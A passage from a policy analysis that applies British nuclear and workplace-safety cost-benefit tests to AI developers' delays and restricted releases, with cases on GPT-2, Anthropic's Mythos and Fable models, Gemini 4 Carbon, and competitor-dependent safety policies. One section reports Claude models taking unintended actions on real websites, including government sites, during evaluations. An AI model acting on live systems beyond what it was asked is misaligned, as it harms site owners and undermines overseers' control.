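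*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to classify a delay that doesn't depend on how the delay is described. It notes that deployment comes in many types and degrees, and that a safety case holds only for a stated context, including who can use the model and how. A release to 50 vetted companies and a release to everyone would therefore need different safety arguments. The paper also assumes that a system is unsafe until its developer makes a convincing case that it is safe. On this approach, a developer that has shown only the smaller release to be safe is not stopping an activity when it holds back the larger one, because it has not yet justified starting it.

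That describes a nuclear company well, because it needs permission before it starts a reactor, but most employers under the 1974 Act need no permission to begin work. If Parliament required a licence to release models, waiting for the licence would not count as a measure, and nobody would have to show that the wait was proportionate. Once licensed, the developer would still have to compare the cost of each further precaution with the risk.

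Finally, a regulator could ask whether a less costly option would be enough. This would keep stopping from always being the preferred option, but it would not distinguish precautions from decisions to stop, since a company should not have to bear an unnecessary cost in either case.

The question about protective work is the most useful of the four because it shows what the pause contributes to safety. A realistic condition for ending the pause usually follows from that work. The question about cheaper options then helps decide whether the duty-holder must take the precaution.

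### Comparing options from the safest down

ONR expects a company facing a complex or unfamiliar risk to list its options, including partial measures, and work down from the safest until it reaches an option, or combination of options, that is reasonably practicable. ONR also notes that a company can sometimes put a quick, simple measure in place early and complete a fuller one later.

Even the safest options on such a list normally allow the plant to keep running. ONR prefers eliminating a hazard to controlling it, but its example of elimination is replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that does not burn, so the machine can still be used. Similarly, an AI developer might train a model without dangerous biological data, and the model could still answer questions about other subjects.

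Whether a developer must withhold a model can depend on which comparison is used. In the invented example below, the costs are the developer's own losses, as on the middle view. "Remaining harm" means the harm expected under each option.

| Option, safest first | Remaining harm | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Never release the model | £0 | £350 million |
| Delay the release to everyone for eight weeks to finish a safeguard | £4 million | £60 million |
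| Release to vetted users now and to everyone else in eight weeks | £5 million | £45 million |
| Release to everyone now with a broad temporary filter | £12 million | £20 million |
| Release to everyone now with no new safeguard | £40 million | £0 |

Comparing withholding the model with releasing it unprotected overstates the benefit of withholding, because it includes protection that the developer could get much more cheaply another way. On that comparison, withholding prevents £40 million of harm. At a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must sacrifice up to £400 million to prevent that harm, so it would have to give up the model.

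The result changes when each option is compared with the next one down. Withholding prevents £4 million more harm than the eight-week delay and costs £290 million more, against a limit of £40 million, so the developer may refuse it. The eight-week delay prevents £1 million more harm than starting with vetted users and costs £15 million more, against a limit of £10 million, so the developer may refuse that too. Starting with vetted users prevents £7 million more harm than the temporary filter and costs £25 million more. That is within the limit of £70 million, so the developer must start with vetted users.

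ONR's guide does not set out this arithmetic, but it follows from looking for the safest option that is reasonably practicable. Stopping can stay on the list of options without automatically being chosen. The method depends on developers listing the options honestly, because they could leave out an option they disliked or add one that was unrealistically cheap. ONR expects companies to record every option they considered, which gives inspectors a record to check.

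### When the risk is intolerable

ONR's guidance on ageing plants states that a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. ONR expects a company facing such a risk to stop operating the facility, unless there is no safer alternative. Lost profit and lost cures are therefore irrelevant to whether the company must stop. The exception depends on safety, and might apply to a waste store that would be more dangerous if its operators abandoned it.

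ONR generally expects a new facility to meet its Basic Safety Levels from the start. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a limit on risk above which it could not release a model, however much the delay cost. Developers' current thresholds do not work like that. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it still planned to release the model broadly, while at first limiting its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Reaching the threshold led to extra precautions and a restricted release, which may have been sensible, but it did not stop the activity.

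### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI made the best-known early decision to hold back a model. It announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of convincing text, but published only a much smaller version, citing the danger of misuse such as misleading news stories, impersonation and spam. It later gave research partners access to the full model.

OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, nearly nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile it studied how to detect text written by the model, and its partners examined possible misuse and bias. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Earlier it had named some of the uses that people might have to go without, including writing assistants and better translation, and had admitted that it was not sure its decision was right. OpenAI lost little if any income by waiting,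 because it was not selling the model.

Protective work filled much of the nine months, and the public had a weaker version throughout. But in February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, so an inspector could reasonably have treated the decision then as withholding. By May OpenAI was describing a staged release, in which it would assess the effects of each version before publishing the next. That made the same pause easier to defend as a precaution. Since Asquith required the duty-holder to weigh risk and sacrifice beforehand, a developer should write down the purpose of a pause when it begins.

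### Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In the system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic said it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, access to the model went to launch partners including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it for defensive security work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

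Anthropic did not intend to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to offer models of the same class once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. It would first try new safeguards on a less risky model. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, quoted this plan and thought the extra time for defenders made it a reasonable trade-off.

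Anthropic planned to withhold Mythos Preview permanently, but it was only delaying the general release of similar abilities. It is more useful to call the pause a delay, because customers want what a model can do and have little reason to care about its name. On that description, the pause was a precaution, since it had a realistic end condition and both Anthropic and the software companies had protective work to do.

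On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with additional safeguards. Separate AI systems look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They pass these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Existing Mythos Preview users could move to Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity restrictions.

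Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. For the time being, most requests about biology and chemistry would go to the older model, even though Anthropic thought Fable 5 had great potential for science. Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad safeguards so that it could release the model safely as soon as possible. This was a choice between options of the kind ONR describes, in which Anthropic preferred a shorter delay with a wider restriction to waiting for a more precise filter.

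The restriction on Mythos lasted longer than the delay to Fable. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no clear timeline for expanding access to Mythos 5 through a more standardised programme for vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that by September the public could use a newer version, Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners. An open-ended restriction can still be a precaution, as a permanent speed limit can. The lack of an end date is more troubling when nobody outside the company can use a model.

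Some limits had reasons other than safety. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5 and planned to remove it from its standard subscription plans on 23 June until it had enough computing capacity. Income lost because of limited capacity would not count as a cost of safety. An inspector would also have to ask whether limited capacity would have delayed a general release in April regardless of the risk.

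Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and then restored it. Suspending a model that customers already use resembles a reactor outage more closely than delaying a launch does. Under HSE's draft rule, the lost income would count as a cost only if Anthropic suspended access to put a safety measure in place.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google's restriction on Gemini 4 Carbon was much shorter. When Google announced the model on 28 October 2026, it gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google promised a broad release "as soon as possible" after collecting feedback and improving the model's guardrails. The defenders received Carbon through Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which gives organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies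 time to strengthen their defences before new threats arrive.

The wider release began on 10 November, 13 days after the announcement. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) lists the new users as developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Consumers needed a subscription, which started at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). That remaining limit looks like an ordinary commercial decision about price, so Google could not count income lost from excluded consumers as a sacrifice for safety.

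The 13-day restriction fits the pattern of a precaution, because Google gave a safety reason for it and a condition for ending it, and defenders could use the model in the meantime. Franzen noted that most developers and businesses had to wait. Their loss was smaller than it might have been, because Google's previous model, Argon, had reached paying users two weeks before Carbon was announced (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*).

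Before judging even a short delay worthwhile, a regulator would want to know what Google changed in the guardrails during those 13 days and which flaws the defenders repaired. If they changed and repaired very little, the delay sacrificed few benefits but may have protected hardly anyone.

### Live internet access in evaluations

Developers also restrict what their models can do before release. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This restricted its own models under test, and no customer lost a product.

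The suspension is easier to classify as a precaution than a delayed launch is, because Anthropic's reason was safety and testing could continue in a reduced form without the live internet. The length of the suspension matters less than whether Anthropic uses the time to find a safer way to run the tests that need real websites.

The most important possible loss is test information, which none of the three views covers well. If a model behaves differently on the real internet, offline tests may miss a danger that later appears among customers. ONR expects companies to consider whether a safety measure creates new risks, so the developer should count a less informative test as a risk, not as a forgone benefit. If the suspension delayed a product, any lost sales would raise the usual dispute about the developer's own losses.

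### Cryptographic findings

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

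The companies gave no date for publication. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods that do not share the weaknesses. They brought the deadline forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, and expect to move critical systems sooner. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Once most important systems have moved, there will be much less reason for secrecy, so the companies could make the restriction easier to defend by naming that as the condition for publishing.

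In their statement, the companies do not name any loss from keeping the methods secret, although other cryptographers might have learned from them. The companies do argue against slowing cryptographic research itself, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

In the formula, that claim concerns the reduction in probability. If other people will soon find the same weaknesses, pausing the research removes little risk, and a developer could refuse to pause even if it cost fairly little, without counting any lost public benefit as a cost. The two companies made their discoveries separately, which gives the argument some support. But two leading American laboratories are not typical of the adversaries that concern them, so a pause might still have given defenders some time. Both companies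 also have an interest in continuing the research.

### The decisions under the three views

In nearly all these cases, some people kept access or protective work continued, so the developer could not easily have argued that it was not running the activity. Mythos Preview comes closest to withholding, but only if each named model counts as a separate activity. The table applies the British test to decisions the developers made for their own reasons.

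| Decision | Precaution or stopping? | Strict view counts | Middle view also counts | Broad view also counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, staged release | Unclear in February 2019, a precaution by May | Research on misuse and detection | Almost nothing, as OpenAI was not selling the model | Delayed research and writing tools |
| Mythos Preview, limited to partners | Precaution if the activity is offering models of this class | Building and testing safeguards | Sales lost before June, unless capacity would have prevented them | Losses to users and scientists without access |
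| Fable 5, filters on some subjects | Precaution | Building and running the filters | Sales lost because of the filters | Slower research in biology and chemistry |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, defenders first | Precaution | Improving the guardrails | Margin lost over 13 days, less what Argon earned | The wait for developers, businesses and scientists |
| Internal evaluations, no live internet | Precaution | Extra cost of testing offline | Sales lost if a product is late | Users' losses if a product is late |
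| Cryptographic findings, methods unpublished | Precaution while systems move to new encryption | Security for the findings | Any income lost through secrecy | Delayed progress in cryptography |

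## How much a delay loses, and for whom

A loss can belong in the comparison and still be small. An eight-week delay may eliminate some of a developer's income, postpone it or shift it to a rival. The people waiting for the model may already have something nearly as good. Judging by the evidence from 2026, the four losses differ in size.

### Income and the next release

Frontier models now have short commercial lives. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, offered Fable 5.1 by September and announced Fable 5.2 in November, so Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were each its newest version for roughly two or three months. Google released models faster in the autumn. Gemini 4 Argon reached paying users in mid-October, Carbon went on wide release on 10 November and Neon followed on 18 November. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Google continues to accelerate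 its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

A model still earns money after a newer one appears, and customers who move to their supplier's newer model go on paying the same company. What fades is the extra income from being ahead of rivals. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) has a half-life of 6 to 12 months, so half the lead has gone after that time. This is an analyst's round figure, and it describes test scores, not sales. If the extra income fades at the same rate, a delay of d weeks loses the following share of it, where H is the half-life in weeks:

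share lost = 1 − 2^(−d/H)

The formula assumes that rivals improve on the same dates whether or not the developer releases its model. In the table, the shortest half-life is an assumption based on the time between Anthropic's recent releases, and the other two are the low and high ends of PitchBook's range.

| Half-life of the lead | Lost in a five-week delay | Lost in an eight-week delay |
|---|---|---|
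| 13 weeks | 23 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 26 weeks | 12 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 52 weeks | 6 per cent | 10 per cent |

Whether the developer gets any of this back depends on when it releases its next model. HSE's draft rule treats income as deferred only if the whole sales period moves later, so the next model must be delayed too. Google's schedule suggests that this may not happen. Google restricted Carbon for 13 days, then released Neon 8 days after the restriction ended. If Google had already fixed Neon's date, the restriction cut Carbon's time as its newest widely available model from 21 days to 8.

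Developers can train one model while they test another, so delaying one model for safety need not hold up the next. Most of the extra income would then be lost for good. But the Google case is only one example, and customers may keep paying for Carbon after Neon's release. A delay would also push both dates back if it occupied the engineers due to build the next model.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. That is about $1.3 billion a week in revenue and $140 million a week in operating profit. The countable margin for the whole company lies between the two, since operating profit is also net of research and other expenses that would continue during a delay. A single new model would account for only part of that margin.

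Fast growth makes any forecast unreliable. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $9 billion in January 2026, or about $175 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. A forecast that held sales at January's level would have been too low by a factor of more than seven by the third quarter, when revenue worked out at $67 billion a year. HSE warned in its draft of inputs that were wrong by a factor of 3. Anthropic had told investors that annualised revenue would exceed $50 billion by the end of July. That forecast was a better guide than past sales, although a regulator would still have reason to distrust forecasts made for investors in general.

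### Customers who go to a rival

When a developer delays a model and a customer switches to a rival, the rival gains most of what the developer loses. Economists call this a transfer. HM Treasury's *Green Book*, the British government's manual for appraising policies and spending, excludes transfers from the total effect on society because they pass spending power from one person to another without using up resources. Analysts can still show separately who gains and who loses.

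Not every lost sale is a transfer. Suppose a subscription costs £20 a month, the developer spends £8 a month serving the customer, and the service is worth £30 a month to the customer. A rival has the same price and costs, but its service is worth only £28 a month to the customer.

| What the customer does during the delay | Developer | Rival | Customer | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
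| Goes without | Loses £12 | No change | Loses £10 | Lose £22 |
| Subscribes to the rival | Loses £12 | Gains £12 | Loses £2 | Lose £2 |

The developer loses £12 whether the customer goes without or turns to the rival. Society loses more than £12 in the first case and much less in the second. Because the broad view counts losses to anyone, counting the developer's £12 but ignoring the rival's gain would be inconsistent. The broad view can therefore produce a smaller total than the middle view, even though it covers more people.

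The companies' nationality matters too, because a *Green Book* appraisal counts effects on UK society, which generally means UK residents. If a British developer loses customers to an American one, its lost profit is a UK loss that the American company's gain does not offset. If both companies are American, the shift in profit between them barely counts, leaving mostly the £2 or £10 that each British customer loses.

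Anthropic's third quarter is some evidence of how long such losses last. Mowshowitz writes that its models did poorly for a while compared with its rivals', and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 per cent in three months, though this was much slower than in the previous quarter, when the company had expected revenue to more than double, from $4.8 billion to $10.9 billion. Mowshowitz mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak at that time of year, and he expected growth to pick up again.

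A few months of weaker models thus seem to have slowed the arrival of new business without driving existing customers away. PitchBook's explanation is that customers build Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into their software pipelines and compliance procedures that they do not drop it when another model scores better. This reluctance to switch protects a developer that is a few weeks late with an upgrade, but it hurts one that is late entering a new market, because its rival's customers will be just as reluctant to move.

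Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public describes a greater danger. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to competitors if it fails. A developer that believed this would place a very high value on keeping up with its rivals. But the danger comes mainly from falling behind in development, and a company that delays a public release can keep using the finished model in its own research.

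### National advantage

A country's lead, like a company's, is relative, so one country's loss is largely another's gain. Most of the loss cancels out worldwide, but a government appraising its own policy has reason to count it. How much Britain loses depends on who developed the model. If a British regulator delayed an American developer's model, British users would lose some weeks of service, but Britain's position as a producer of AI would weaken little.

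The state can also still use a model while its public release is delayed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders for months before the public could use anything similar, and a developer could give a government early access on the same terms. The main national loss would then be slower adoption by ordinary businesses.

The loss from a delay also depends on how far ahead a country's developers are. Suppose they are six months ahead and one of them releases a model eight weeks late. The lead falls permanently to about four months only if all of the country's later models are also eight weeks late. If those models are on schedule, the next release restores the six-month lead.

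### Benefits that do not need the delayed model

Much of AI's current benefit to patients comes from narrow systems that a pause on frontier models would not affect. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening and raised no more false alarms than pairs of radiologists working without it, who detected 73.8 per cent.

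That means screening identifies 67 more of every 1,000 women who have cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant. The AI in this trial reads mammograms. Clinics can buy such a system whether or not Anthropic or Google releases its next general-purpose model, so a developer could not count these cancers as losses from delaying that model.

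Other benefits are already available from older general-purpose models, which stay on sale during the delay. If a new model drafts a hospital discharge letter in four minutes and an older one takes five, the delay loses the hospital one minute per letter. The whole benefit is lost only for uses that no existing model can manage, and those uses are the hardest to predict before release.

### Does slow adoption make a delay cheap?

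The public would also lose less from a delay if something other than the model limits how quickly the benefits arrive. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organisational change will limit the speed of AI's effects on society more than progress in the models will. They expect models to keep improving quickly and to be transformative. Narayanan and Kapoor had already set out the idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

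Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They treat this as a reason to ask whether trials could be faster, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They also think that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, so their position does not support either releasing models as fast as possible or holding them back.

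A delay in discovering a drug can cause many deaths even if long trials follow. Suppose a drug will prevent 1,000 deaths a year and researchers discover it eight weeks late. If each stage follows directly from the one before, the drug reaches patients eight weeks late whether its trials take three years or ten, and about 154 people die who would have lived. A seven-year trial only moves those deaths further into the future, which would reduce their present value by about 10 per cent at HSE's discount rate for health.

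A shortage of places in trials would have a different effect. If hospitals can test only ten drugs a year and twenty are already waiting, an eight-week delay will not change how many they test. The delay then harms patients only if the late drug is better than the one that takes its place. The argument from slow institutions is therefore stronger when capacity is limited than when the process is merely long.

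The figure of 154 deaths is also correct only if nobody could have found the drug without the delayed model. If the chance that nobody could have is one in five, the expected loss is about 31 deaths. The benefit to medicine as a whole is deferred, since the drug does arrive, but the loss is permanent for the people who die in those eight weeks. A table that recorded only the drug's approval date would not show that loss.

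People who expect AI to move much faster reject the comparison with electricity. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes their view, on which superintelligence could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that rate, an eight-week pause by every developer would mean losing about a year and a half of progress at today's speed. If institutions limited the speed-up to a factor of two, the loss would be 16 weeks. Delaying one model while several other good ones were available would lose far less.

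The best evidence that frontier models speed research directly comes from mathematics and from AI research itself. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof with software that checks every step. The result did not have to wait for a clinical trial or a purchasing committee.

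When OpenAI's researchers gave its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March (OpenAI, 2026, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*). Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

These results fit much of what Kapoor and colleagues say. They accept that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, and a machine-checked proof is the clearest example. But they see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended research. In their first evaluations of frontier agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the agents' papers. Still, the Riemann proof shows that some of the most valued scientific results can now arrive without institutions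 changing first. In fields like that, delaying a model could delay the benefits to the public by just as long.

Both examples, however, come from people who worked at the companies that built the models. A delay in public release need not have stopped either, because Alpöge and OpenAI's researchers did not depend on public release for access. The delay would have affected mathematicians and scientists elsewhere, though releasing the models only to researchers could have reduced their loss. A pause in development would have affected the companies' own researchers too.

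### When a rival releases anyway

If another developer releases a similar model during the delay, the public loses less, because people can use that model instead. The delay also prevents less harm, because criminals can use that model too. The size of both reductions depends on the other model's safeguards as well as its abilities.

Suppose a developer's model would bring the public benefits worth £25 million a week, but without a finished safeguard, misuse would cause expected harm of £5 million a week. The developer delays the release for eight weeks. In the invented cases below, everyone who wanted the delayed model switches to a rival's model as soon as one is released.

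| Rival's release | Benefit lost to the public | Harm prevented by the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | £200 million | £40 million |
| Equally useful and well safeguarded, after three weeks | £75 million | £40 million |
| Equally useful and unsafeguarded, after three weeks | £75 million | £15 million |
| Half as useful to the public, equally open to misuse, after three weeks | £137.5 million | £15 million |
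| Equally useful and unsafeguarded, already on sale | £0 | £0 |

A delay is easier to justify if a rival model has good safeguards, since customers can get the benefits from it without the harm. A delay is harder to justify if the alternative is an open model that criminals can use but ordinary customers find inferior, because it then prevents less harm while customers still lose benefits. So a developer that says only "someone else will release it" has not shown whether its own delay is worthwhile.

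A good rival reduces the public's loss from a delay to very little, but it increases the developer's private loss because customers may leave for good. If there is no rival, customers have nowhere else to go, and many will still be there in eight weeks. The middle and broad views therefore differ most when there is a good rival, because the middle view counts the developer's private loss.

### What developers promise about competitors

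Developers have written this reasoning into their safety policies. In 2023, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It dropped that pledge in February 2026. One of its executives told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

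Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit". Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, and it still listed that version as current on 2 December.

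The policy replaces the general pledge with commitments that depend on competitors. Its promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, broadly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that would dramatically accelerate AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
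- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk.
- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it will not necessarily delay.

A promise to delay while in the lead applies when a delay prevents the most harm and also loses the public the most benefit, because nobody else offers the same dangerous ability. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. Its policy takes the lost benefits into account, since its published risk reports are to explain whether its models' benefits to the world justify the risks. This is close to the broad view of what counts as a cost, with the developer making the judgement.

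*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI published in April 2025, allows the company to relax its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks really have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". These conditions require OpenAI to consider what its own release would add to the risk, which a bare appeal to rivals leaves out, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

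The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describe some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and say that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no single AI company could slow down unless regulators acted.

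Each of these clauses is reasonable for one company, but together they may mean that no company delays its release. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models and each expects the other to release this week. Each can correctly calculate that delaying alone would prevent almost no harm. If both waited eight weeks, they would prevent the full £40 million of harm in the example above. A regulator that assessed each developer separately and treated its rival's plans as fixed would reach the same bad result.

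In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that when there are many developers, the risks depend heavily on how each one builds and tests its models. He began as a biologist and still expects very large benefits in medicine, so he cares about the benefits that going slowly would delay. But on Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company will admit outside evaluators without waiting for other developers, and will slow its models only if the rest of the industry does too.

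### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

Companies that act together also face a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of a paid subscription. The plaintiffs want to represent other paying subscribers across the United States.

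The claim centres on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation on a slower pace and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with his proposals. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and asked governments to support a global effort.

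The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made a binding deal, not just that they publicly agreed with an essay. Their theory of harm is easier to follow. If one developer delays, its customers can go to another, but if all of them delay, customers have no alternative, so the public bears the full loss while no developer falls behind the others. A delay by all of them also improves safety the most, because criminals have no alternative either.

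Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety. According to Fortune, they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

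A legal duty to finish a particular safety test would make every developer it covered wait, even if they had no agreement to do so. A British duty would cover foreign rivals only if Parliament applied it to every model on sale in the country, wherever the developer was based.

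## Whether counting the losses changes the answer

The dispute over which losses count matters only if including a loss changes what the developer must do. Whether it does depends mostly on how much a delay lowers the chance of harm.

In an invented example, an unfinished safeguard might let someone use a model to kill 10,000 people. At a round £2 million a death, the harm is £20 billion. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives a slightly higher value of £2,264,000 for a fatal injury at work, in 2025 prices. On that value the harm would be £22.6 billion, which would lower each threshold below by about 12 per cent. HSE recommends checking how much a result changes with these values, and here they affect it much less than the other inputs do.

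### How much a delay must reduce the risk

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest reduction in probability that obliges the developer to delay:

break-even reduction = cost ÷ (disproportion factor × harm)

On the middle view, the cost is the £400 million of lost income from the earlier eight-week example. At a factor of 10, the break-even reduction in the chance of harm is £400 million ÷ £200 billion, or 0.2 percentage points. If the delay would lower the chance of harm only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, the cost is grossly disproportionate and the developer may release the model.

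On the broad view, the cost also includes the public's loss, which is £4 billion in the table, or about £60 per person in the UK. On the strict view, the cost is only the £10 million for the testing itself. The other two rows leave out that £10 million to keep the figures round.

| What counts as the sacrifice | Cost | Break-even reduction at a factor of 10 | Break-even reduction at a factor of 2 |
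|---|---|---|---|
| Direct costs (strict view) | £10 million | 0.005 points | 0.025 points |
| The developer's lost income (middle view) | £400 million | 0.2 points | 1 point |
| Lost income and public benefit (broad view) | £4.4 billion | 2.2 points | 11 points |

At a factor of 10, the three views give different answers whenever the delay cuts the chance of harm by between 0.005 and 2.2 percentage points. If the reduction is 1 point, the developer must delay on the strict and middle views but not on the broad one. If it is 0.1 points, only the strict view requires the delay. All three views require the delay if the reduction is 5 points, and none does if it is 0.001 points.

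The broad view's threshold is 11 times the middle view's, whether the factor is 2 or 10, because £4.4 billion is 11 times £400 million. Adding the public's loss therefore changes the result more than cutting the factor from 10 to 2. The middle view's threshold also depends on whether the developer eventually recovers its income. If the developer recovers all of its income a year late, the countable loss in the earlier example is £34 million and the threshold falls to 0.017 points, much closer to the strict view's.

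The size of the possible harm moves all three thresholds together. At a factor of 10:

| Possible deaths | Strict view | Middle view | Broad view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 points | 20 points | No reduction is large enough |
| 10,000 | 0.005 points | 0.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 1 million | 0.00005 points | 0.002 points | 0.022 points |

If the model could kill 100 people, the developer may refuse the delay on the broad view, even if the delay would cut the chance of disaster from 100% to zero. For a model that could kill a million, the developer must accept the delay on every view if it lowers that chance by about 1 in 4,500 or more.

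### When the risk is too high for any benefit to excuse

A delay cannot remove more risk than the model creates. So at a factor of 10, the middle and broad views can give different answers about an attack that kills 10,000 people only if the chance of the attack without the delay is above 0.2 per cent, or 1 in 500. British regulators would probably call a risk that high unacceptable before comparing any costs.

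HSE's limit, based on Canvey Island, is 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident killing 50 or more people. Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for an accident killing 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances. A 1 in 500 chance spread evenly over ten years is 1 in 5,000 a year, which equals HSE's limit, but for 200 times as many deaths. HSE rules out a risk in the unacceptable region "whatever the level of benefits", unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity.

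On these figures, the developer may release the model under both the middle and broad views whenever the risk is within HSE's limit, because no delay could then remove as much as 0.2 points. If the risk is well above the limit, the developer must hold the model back however much anyone loses. Only the strict view, or the middle view when the developer expects to recover its income, could require a delay to reduce a tolerable risk.

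This result depends on borrowing a limit that HSE designed for industrial sites. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam. Koessler and colleagues argue that whoever sets a limit should always count benefits, even if a company is not allowed to cite them when applying it. A regulator that expected large benefits from AI might therefore choose a looser limit, and the middle and broad views could then disagree about risks within it.

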